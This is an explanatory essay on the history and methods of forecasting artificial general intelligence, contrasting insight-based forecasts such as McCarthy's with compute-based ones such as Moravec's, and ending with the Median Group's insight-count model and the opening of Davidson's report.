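# How forecasts of advanced AI moved from waiting for breakthroughs to scaling existing methods

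## What a forecast of advanced AI has to assume

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when computers will match people across most intellectual work, or how likely this is by a given year. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. The usual target today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Some forecasters instead predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system could meet one definition years before it met the other, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

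Many earlier forecasters asked how many conceptual discoveries stood between existing programs and a human mind, and guessed how long those discoveries would take. Most detailed forecasting models now start from measurable quantities, such as the computing power companies buy, the data they collect, the number of researchers and the test scores of the latest systems. This change is hard to follow without some vocabulary from machine learning.

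### How developers build a language model

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a weight that sets how strongly one affects the other. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training rather than written by hand. A training program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. After a great many of these steps, the layers can detect useful patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network for images, where early layers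 may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones faces. This approach is called deep learning when the network has many layers.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting what comes next. The training program gives it the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The passage contains the right answer, so developers can use huge amounts of ordinary web text without paying anyone to label it. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

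Three quantities describe such a training run: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the compute, which here means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers carry out. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and each costs around $500 million in computing alone.

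This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much else. If it is given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model useful. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, so a forecaster who counts only pre-training compute now misses part of what makes systems better.

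### Target, input, rate and threshold

Anyone who predicts a date for AGI makes four choices, explicitly or not. They choose a target, which is what they count as AGI, and an input they consider scarce, enough of which would bring AGI about. They also choose the rate at which that input will arrive and a threshold, which is how much of it the target requires.

A toy forecast shows how the parts fit. Take training compute as the scarce input and suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI needs a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run so far used about 10²⁶, and the compute in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If *T* is the threshold, *S* the present level and *g* the yearly growth factor, the wait in years is

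*t* = log(*T*/*S*) / log(*g*).

With these numbers *T*/*S* is 1,000 and the answer is about 4.3 years.

The formula also shows that a change in the growth rate can affect the forecast more than a large error in the threshold. If the threshold is wrong by another factor of 1,000, so that AGI needs 10³² FLOP, the wait only doubles, to 8.6 years, because compute grows exponentially. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), attributes this growth to hardware, which gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, and to investment in hardware, which has grown about 2.5 times a year. If investment levelled off and only the hardware kept improving, the original thousandfold increase would take 17 years.

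Even so, the threshold is usually the least certain part of such a forecast. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and who uses Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, to predict the date. The trend is well documented, but the date also depends on the expert's opinion that this much power will yield AI. Genewein and colleagues similarly consider the growth of compute fairly tractable, because it has been steady for a decade or more, but call the question of what capabilities it will produce hard to answer. Scaling laws, fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, help with this question, but a predicted error is not yet enough to determine which jobs the model can do.

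### Unknown ideas and countable resources

The toy forecast assumed that the scarce input could be counted. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need grind, meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need insight, meaning a new and unexpected idea. Project managers can often estimate fairly well how long the first kind will take. The paper compares the second kind to the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that mathematicians have studied intensively and never proved. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate when a proof will come. If building AI also depends on insight, any predicted date for it should have very wide error bars.

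John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", held a nearly pure version of the insight view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. Of the four parts, he had a target (human-level intelligence) and a scarce input (new ideas) but no rate or threshold, so he gave no date. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1977 article in which McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed at five to 500 years, which is about as wide a range as one should expect from a forecaster who does not know what is missing.

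The toy forecast above is the other pure type. Its scarce input is a resource, and forecasters can plot the resource's past growth and extend it. They account for new ideas by measuring algorithmic progress, the yearly rate at which researchers reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate this rate at about threefold a year and attribute it largely to many small, cumulative improvements, with breakthroughs playing a minor part. Forecasters multiply it by the growth in training compute to get the growth in what they call effective compute. A resource forecaster can therefore agree that AGI will take thousands of new ideas and still give a date, provided the ideas keep coming at the usual pace and no single one is indispensable.

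The two approaches can produce very different forecasts. In a review of forecasting models by the research organisation Epoch AI, with figures from about 2022, a model that estimates the compute AGI would need gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while one that extrapolates from the historical pace of important discoveries gave 8%. The models in the review do not all define the target in the same way, so the gap is not due only to different assumptions about which input is scarce, but it is still very wide for two models of roughly the same event.

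None of this makes a count of resources more accurate in itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a forecast built on grind deserves more trust only if someone has made a good case that grind is enough. In 2014 they thought that few forecasts had made that case convincingly, and they gave as an example of those few the forecasts for whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it.

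### Why the same news moves one forecaster and not the other

A large new AI chip factory would be important news for someone who forecasts AI by counting compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three main bottlenecks in chip production: advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors; the packaging that joins processors to memory; and the fast memory itself. A shortage of any one can hold back the growth of frontier compute, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains, and packaging was the main constraint from late 2024 to early 2025. A factory that relieves the tightest bottleneck supports a higher value of *g* in the formula, and cancelling that factory would push the forecast date back.

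McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, if only someone knew how to program them. On that view, three decades of better chips had not brought AGI noticeably closer, and he would have had little reason to care about another chip factory. A forecaster like McCarthy should instead change his forecast in response to a new idea, or a machine that does something he thought impossible without one.

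People can take the same success as evidence for opposite views. Chess programs beat the best human players by examining enormous numbers of positions. Someone who focuses on compute sees a hard problem that was solved once enough compute was available. McCarthy took the heavy computation as a sign that the programmers did not understand how people play so well with so little of it, and concluded that something was still missing. Since both sides agree about what the programs could do, a list of achievements will not settle the dispute unless they have also agreed in advance which achievement would require the missing idea.

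### A partial change

Some early forecasts already depended on the size and cost of machines, so the shift from waiting for ideas to counting chips was not a clean one. Muehlhauser reports that in 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the main difficulty was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more would produce that of a Newton. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far beyond any human intellect to about 1994, give or take ten years.

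The insight view still has supporters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether present training techniques will level off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability crux" for the question of whether more compute and data will take existing deep learning systems to AGI. The policy institute RAND published the report, but language models drafted most of it, so it is safer to use as a guide to the dispute than as a source of facts. According to the report, both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so the evidence that would help decide between them is whether training runs costing $10 billion or more produce systems that can handle tasks unlike anything in their training.

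Yann LeCun, a sceptic who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. His proposed alternative learns by observing the world rather than by predicting tokens, but it is also a form of deep learning. He therefore thinks current methods are inadequate if "current methods" means language models, but it is much less clear that he thinks so if it means deep learning in general. Forecasters often don't specify which they mean, so two people who disagree about whether current methods suffice may have different methods in mind.

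### Four questions for comparing forecasts

Because forecasts can differ in their target, their scarce input and their idea of what counts as evidence, a comparison of dates alone is not very informative. Four questions get further:

1. Which input does the forecaster treat as scarce?
2. How does the forecaster get from that input to a date or a probability?
3. What evidence would move the forecast?
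4. How has it fared so far?

The last question is the hardest to answer. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's. People tend to judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but a forecaster who names a year decades away gets no such feedback. Until that year comes, one can check only the intermediate claims, such as how fast compute would grow or what a system would be able to do by a certain date. Some forecasts include many such claims, but McCarthy's forecast of five to 500 years includes none and can't be shown to be wrong before 2477.

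## Moravec's hardware forecasts and other early hopes for scale

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and former student of McCarthy's, was one of the first to forecast when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing it needs. In the early 1970s he wrote programs that judged distance by comparing camera images. His laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI research, was far too slow to do even this at the speed of human sight. Moravec concluded that AI lacked computing power, while McCarthy and most of the field thought existing machines were fast enough.

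### A million PDP-10s

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated the gap between a PDP-10 and a brain in two ways. The first covered only vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each picture, and handles ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for one, so by this estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast (10,000 × 160). Moravec cut this figure to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

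For the second estimate, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state a thousand times a second. This gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, compared with at most 10⁷ for the PDP-10. The ratio of these figures is four million, though Moravec gave it as about a million.

Moravec estimated that $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, so the million machines needed to match a human would cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, but he expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and a tenfold fall over the five after that. Human-equivalent hardware would then cost $1 million in 1986. At the historical rate, the same thousandfold fall would take 15 years, until 1991.

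Neither date includes time for writing the software. Moravec thought that powerful machines would speed this up, because researchers could try wasteful methods, compare them by experiment and refine the ones that worked. He compared this to flight, where with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the aerodynamics afterwards.

McCarthy replied the same month. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do all the processing for a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Researchers who already knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore demonstrate it on existing hardware by waiting that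 long.

This is a good objection to the claim that known methods lacked only speed, since a slow computer delays a correct program without making it wrong. It is weaker against Moravec's argument about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't test many programs. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

### From the retina to the brain

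Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its function fairly well, and programmers had written code for similar tasks. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion in each image, at ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

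10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. He called it a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10¹³. With the 1998 paper's neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, that method gives only 10¹². Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, started from the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that a given amount of tissue takes about the same resources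 from an animal whether it forms one large neuron or two small ones, so evolution should get as much computation as it can from each unit of volume.

The estimates therefore range over a factor of 10,000. That range shifts the date by about 13 years if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, and by about 27 years if it doubles every two years.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the match as support for his estimate. But Sandberg's figure would imply an efficiency of about 1/3,000, and nobody knew enough about Kasparov's brain to rule that out.

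### Which date did he predict?

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. That 10,000-fold fall in price over 20 years implies that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. The 2010 date was for hardware, and the book put human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. People sometimes treat 2010 as his date for AGI, as Yudkowsky did in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) when he criticised the method.

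In his 1998 forecast, Moravec reported that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 26.6 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in 2043, 2030 or 2017, respectively. Moravec predicted that cheap hardware would reach that level in the 2020s, and in *Robot*, the book that followed, he expected robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040.

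| Written | Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million of small processors | 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

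Moravec's last forecast put the date about 40 years later than his first. He had raised the threshold a hundredfold and cut the budget a thousandfold, which together account for about 25 of those years at 18-month doublings. Much of the rest comes from his early estimate of computer prices. In 1976 he thought $1,000 would already buy nearly the power of a PDP-10, but by his later figures an ordinary computer at that price did not reach 1 MIPS, roughly a PDP-10's speed, until 1990.

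Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made similar forecasts around 2000. Both started from the number of operations the brain performs each second and arrived at the late 2020s. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which reviews many such predictions, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Legg's 2008 prediction that computers would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Those years have now come, and whether he was right depends heavily on what counts as human level.

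Moravec's hardware predictions for supercomputers held up well. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. This was about six years earlier than *Mind Children* had predicted, and it cost less. Nobody was using the machine to pursue human-level AI, as Moravec had expected. In 1998 he had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap computers, and did not foresee companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. He did expect training to be separate from use, with factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's doing the learning and robots running copies of the result.

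### Did performance follow computing power?

Moravec's forecast of machine intelligence depended on AI improving as researchers got faster computers. General computing power had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990 without a matching improvement in AI, which seemed to count against him. He replied that AI researchers had not had access to the extra power. Their budgets had shrunk and were shared among more people, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. From then on, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars over long distances.

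Moravec also listed what vision programs could do at each speed. At 1 MIPS they could track a white line, at 10 MIPS they could follow complex grey patches, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. He had a longer record for chess, where the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-millionfold, or about 23 doublings, so ratings rose roughly 80 points per doubling. This calculation attributes the whole gain to computing, although programmers also found better ideas over those forty years.

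In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an attempt to separate the effects of hardware and software by comparing the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern program. Modern software could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more by that test. But Christiano added that software looks far more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not make good use of that much extra computing. Extending the early trend would not have revealed this limit.

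The economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason why progress on those should keep pace with improvements in computers. He also asked whether Moravec's view implied firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

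Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach AI in year 20. The hardware is ready in year 17 if the same budget pays for 125 researchers with eight times the computing each, and in year 14 if it pays for ten researchers with $10 million machines. The model doesn't show whether ten people could make the necessary discoveries in time, and Moravec thought they could not, because AI would take too much trial and error. Hanson asked for the production function the model lacked, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines, but neither of them had the data to write one.

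### The perceptron

Moravec wanted more computing for whatever methods turned out to work. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had placed his hopes in a particular method, the perceptron, an early neural network announced in 1958. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. If the output is wrong, a learning rule adjusts the weights. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the first full machine had a grid of 400 light sensors and filled a room.

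The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt was hardly more cautious. In an interview reproduced in Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025), he named love, hope and despair when asked what the perceptron could not do. The hope was that larger networks with more training would progress from recognizing simple patterns to doing most of what people do.

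In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. In a standard example, a perceptron must answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. Each input alone must pass the threshold, so *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so *θ* is at least zero. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *θ*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. Training can't fix this because no correct weights exist.

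Extra layers remove this limit, and a report edited by Rosenblatt (1963) shows that his group was already studying four-layer perceptrons. But researchers did not yet have a good way to train all the layers together. Mitchell attributes the success of deep networks after about 2010 to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Rosenblatt was therefore right that this family of networks could become much more capable, but extra sensors and training would not have been enough.

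### Cyc and the hope for enough knowledge

Most AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s instead wrote programs that reasoned with explicit symbols and rules. *A brief history of AI* (2021) notes that these programs solved toy problems by combining simple steps, but many real problems were intractable. If a program must choose among ten options at every step, even a computer 1,000 times faster lets it look only three steps further ahead.

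One remedy was to give programs more knowledge so that they had less to search. The expert systems of the 1980s used rules written by specialists, and often failed on cases the rules did not cover. According to Mitchell, this happened because the specialists also relied on common sense without noticing, and so never wrote it down.

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language, and the program drew conclusions from them. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough entries, it would understand ordinary text well enough to learn the rest by reading. The collection grew to millions of entries over the following decades and had some commercial uses, but Cyc did not develop the general competence he expected. In 2021 Mitchell counted Lenat's work among many attempts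 to give machines common sense, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to do it.

Hanson's fellow researchers might have said that Cyc still had too few entries. That claim would have been hard to disprove without a predicted threshold or a test of how much each batch of entries improved the program. Moravec thought instead that the symbolic researchers had copied only conscious thought, and that most human skill is unconscious and needs vast computing power as well as vast knowledge.

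### A first step towards what?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the reasoning behind all such hopes the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that every improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a single line that ends in human-level AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon. The monkey is higher than before and may go on to climb taller trees, but it can climb no higher than the top of the tallest one. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle in AI was common sense.

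In Moravec's shingle analogy, by contrast, the builder really does lack power. Neither analogy shows which case AI resembles. Dreyfus gives a reason not to assume that a trend leads to the goal. But showing that it does not requires identifying the obstacle and explaining why more of the same will not overcome it. Minsky and Papert did this for the simple perceptron. Common sense is a much vaguer obstacle, and it is harder to tell when a program has overcome it.

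Mitchell lists the first-step fallacy among four mistakes that she thinks explain AI's repeated cycles of optimism, disappointment and funding cuts. Another is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Machines do well at chess and badly at things a one-year-old can do, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec himself drew a different lesson from it. In *ripples and puddles* he allowed that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". If perception feels effortless only because evolution has given us so much machinery for it, that is a reason to want more computing.

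Mitchell also warns against naming programs and tests after human abilities, since a program can score well on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts. This matters for any forecast based on test scores. Finally, she disputes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, which she connects to plans to match the brain's computing capacity and then write the software. She cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. However, that research is about people and does not show that a machine must work the same way.

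The failed predictions Mitchell recounts are good evidence that AI experts tend to be overconfident. They are weaker evidence against scaling, because many of them had little to do with it. For example, Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years rested on confidence in symbolic programs. Mitchell left open whether more layers and training data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

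### How good was the record?

Some present-day forecasters think the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, and there is a reasonable case for this. In 1998 Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. He correctly expected much cheaper computing to bring much better AI. After the progress of the 2020s, his guess looks a good deal better than theirs.

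But this judgement relies on his later forecasts. The 1976 essay put human-equivalent hardware within reach by 1986, and that forecast failed. Moravec also expected progress to come through a huge robotics industry, whereas the most capable systems of the 2020s grew out of models trained on text. And since his estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more in either direction, a roughly correct date would be partly luck.

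Moravec, Rosenblatt and Lenat all lacked a measured relation between the input they wanted to scale and the performance they expected from it. Moravec came closest, but his chess ratings reflected improvements in both hardware and software, and his list of vision tasks had only a few steps. Lenat could have tested Cyc on unfamiliar everyday questions after every 100,000 entries and plotted the scores, and a flat line would have been an early warning. Researchers later measured such curves for neural networks. Even a smooth curve would not have answered Dreyfus, since one could also plot how high the monkey climbed against its hours of practice. A forecaster would still have needed a reason to think that the measured skill leads to general intelligence.

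## The Median Group's count of missing insights

McCarthy gave no date for AGI because he did not know how many new ideas it needed or how fast they would come. The Median Group, a small research group on global catastrophic risks, tried to estimate both. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the group's launch to 2018. That year, the group published an interactive model, later revised, that forecasts AGI from a list of past discoveries.

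### From a list of discoveries to a waiting time

The group began by listing the major technical insights behind present-day AI and who discovered them. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources. It wanted to separate these advances from the effects of computing power, which it thought was too expensive and limited to advance AI on its own. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a short forum post, the list goes back to China's Han dynasty, around two thousand years ago.

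The group found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945. This is surprising, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously since then. Perhaps each new insight takes more work than the last. But people who compile historical lists may also tend to pick a similar number of highlights from each decade, however much happened in it. If so, we can learn little about AI from the constant rate.

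To get a forecast, the user of the model guesses what percentage of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. It therefore has no date of its own. A simplified version shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose AGI needs *T* insights and researchers have found a share *f* of them in *Y* years. They have been finding *fT*/*Y* a year and have (1 − *f*)*T* to go, so at the same rate the remaining time is

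(1 − *f*)*T* ÷ (*fT*/*Y*) = *Y*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

The table uses *Y* = 70, which is close to the 73 years between 1945 and 2018. The results are illustrative and did not come from the Median Group's model.

| Share of insights already found | Expected years remaining |
|---|---|
| 20% | 280 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 4 |

*T* cancels out, so a list of 50 insights and a list of 500 give the same wait. The historical research provides only evidence that the rate has been steady. *f* determines the answer, and it depends on insights that are not on the list because nobody has had them yet.

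The Median Group allowed for some of this uncertainty by using a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, for the number of insights required. In the simplest version, the probability that AGI needs more than *k* times the insights found so far is *k*^(−α). A larger α means that the forecaster thinks the list is closer to complete. If α is 1, there is an even chance that the total is more than double the present count, and so that the wait is more than another 70 years. If the forecaster's median guess is that 80% of the insights have been found, α is about 3.1. The median wait is then about 18 years, but there is still a 12% chance of waiting more than 70.

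The group also took the opposite approach in 2018, after someone presented its members with a scenario in which AGI might arrive soon. They made a rough estimate of whether developers could train AGI with deep reinforcement learning, a method that already existed. The estimate depended partly on another number that nobody knew: how much harder real life is than the board game Go, at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players.

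### Russell's four breakthroughs

A forecaster can make the guess at *f* less arbitrary by saying what is missing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, did so in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible*. He thought that human-level AI still needed systems that could:

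1. understand human language in more than a superficial way;
2. manage their own thinking, so that they spend it on what is useful for the task;
3. learn concepts and theories cumulatively, using what they already know;
4. reason and plan over long periods.

Russell considered planning the most important of these. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about how to move one's muscles. People manage because they think in larger units, such as staying in lane or driving to the office, without planning each small movement. Russell has also described this missing ability as discovering new actions. The rules of Go define the moves available to a program, but a machine in the real world would have to work out for itself which larger units are useful.

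He did not give a date, and he warned that breakthroughs can happen overnight. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called extracting atomic energy impossible, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason to distrust an expert who says a discovery is far away. It is a weaker reason to expect AGI suddenly, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938 or run the first reactor until 1942.

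Russell's list also contains four breakthroughs, and a single lucky discovery would provide only one of them. If each had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance of having all four would be about 6%. They are probably not independent, since a good way of learning concepts might also help with planning, so the true chance could be much higher.

An online commentator listed Russell's four items alongside two abilities that AI already had but that someone in 1960 might have listed as missing. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text and do simple arithmetic. The commentator then asked whether GPT-3 meant that language comprehension would not be an obstacle after all. That would leave cumulative learning, discovering new actions and managing one's own thinking.

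On a list this short, a debatable judgement about a single program can halve the forecast. Before GPT-3, AI had two of the six abilities, so *f* was one third, and the formula projects another 128 years from the 64 since the Dartmouth conference. Counting language as achieved with GPT-3 raises *f* to one half and cuts the wait to 64 years. One more ability would cut it to 32. The commentator did not do this calculation, and the years it gives are not reliable.

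The judgement was debatable, because Russell had asked for real understanding of language without giving a test for it, and simple arithmetic is a weak test. Later models became far better with language, but some critics still deny that they understand it.

Of the other items, cumulative learning is perhaps the most clearly unsolved. A language model can use what it reads during a task, but its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it won't build on the experience later unless developers retrain it or give it a store of notes. The management of thinking is harder to classify. Models that write out intermediate steps can check a result or abandon a bad approach, which is at least part of what Russell wanted. LeCun, however, argues that language models still cannot plan. A forecaster who counts breakthroughs has to mark each of these abilities as found or missing, even though machines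 seem to be acquiring some of them gradually.

### What should go on the list?

People who list past insights know which ones turned out to matter. Someone carefully compiling such a list in 1985 would probably have given a lot of space to expert systems and very little to neural networks, so their estimate of *f* would have counted progress on an approach that most of the field later abandoned. A list will also tend to miss recent insights, because the importance of a new idea may take years to become clear, so a rate that looks constant could really be rising. A list that misses half the insights in every decade gives the same answer as a complete one, but a list that is less complete for some decades than for others can skew the result.

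Insights also differ in importance. A method for training every layer of a neural network matters more than most later refinements of it, yet each counts as one entry. *More Insight Timelines* mainly calls for a similar list for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but it also calls for judgements of relative importance to go with such lists. Those judgements would help the Median Group's count too.

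A count of the missing insights would not show how hard they are to find. Suppose researchers found 90 of 100 insights in 70 years. The last ten would take about eight years if they are as hard as the average earlier one, and 39 years if they are five times as hard. Researchers may well have found the easy ones first, but there are far more researchers now.

Whoever compiles the list must also decide what counts as one insight. People still disagree about whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a breakthrough or a clever combination of older ideas. Some people prefer a much larger unit. In 2026, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how long it would take for a new paradigm to arrive.

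The most serious objection is that more resources may replace some of the missing insights. By the Median Group's definition, a technique that halves the compute needed for a training run is an insight, but a developer without it can buy twice as many chips instead. In contrast, no amount of compute would have removed the limit on the simple perceptron. A list that includes both kinds of insight will exaggerate how many discoveries are needed for AGI.

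Suppose AGI needs 140 insights and researchers have found 70 of them in 70 years. The formula gives another 70 years. If cheaper computing then makes 40 of the missing insights unnecessary, the wait drops to 30 years without any new discovery. In 2018, the Median Group reasonably thought that more computing would not be enough by itself. But much larger training runs since then have produced models that can do many things a forecaster in 2018 might have thought required missing insights. This is evidence that the list of required insights isn't fixed. It doesn't show that more computing can replace everything left on the list, and developers were also improving their methods during those years.

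### A forecast that names no missing idea

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI without saying what was missing. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns once a year how much time, labour and computing has gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

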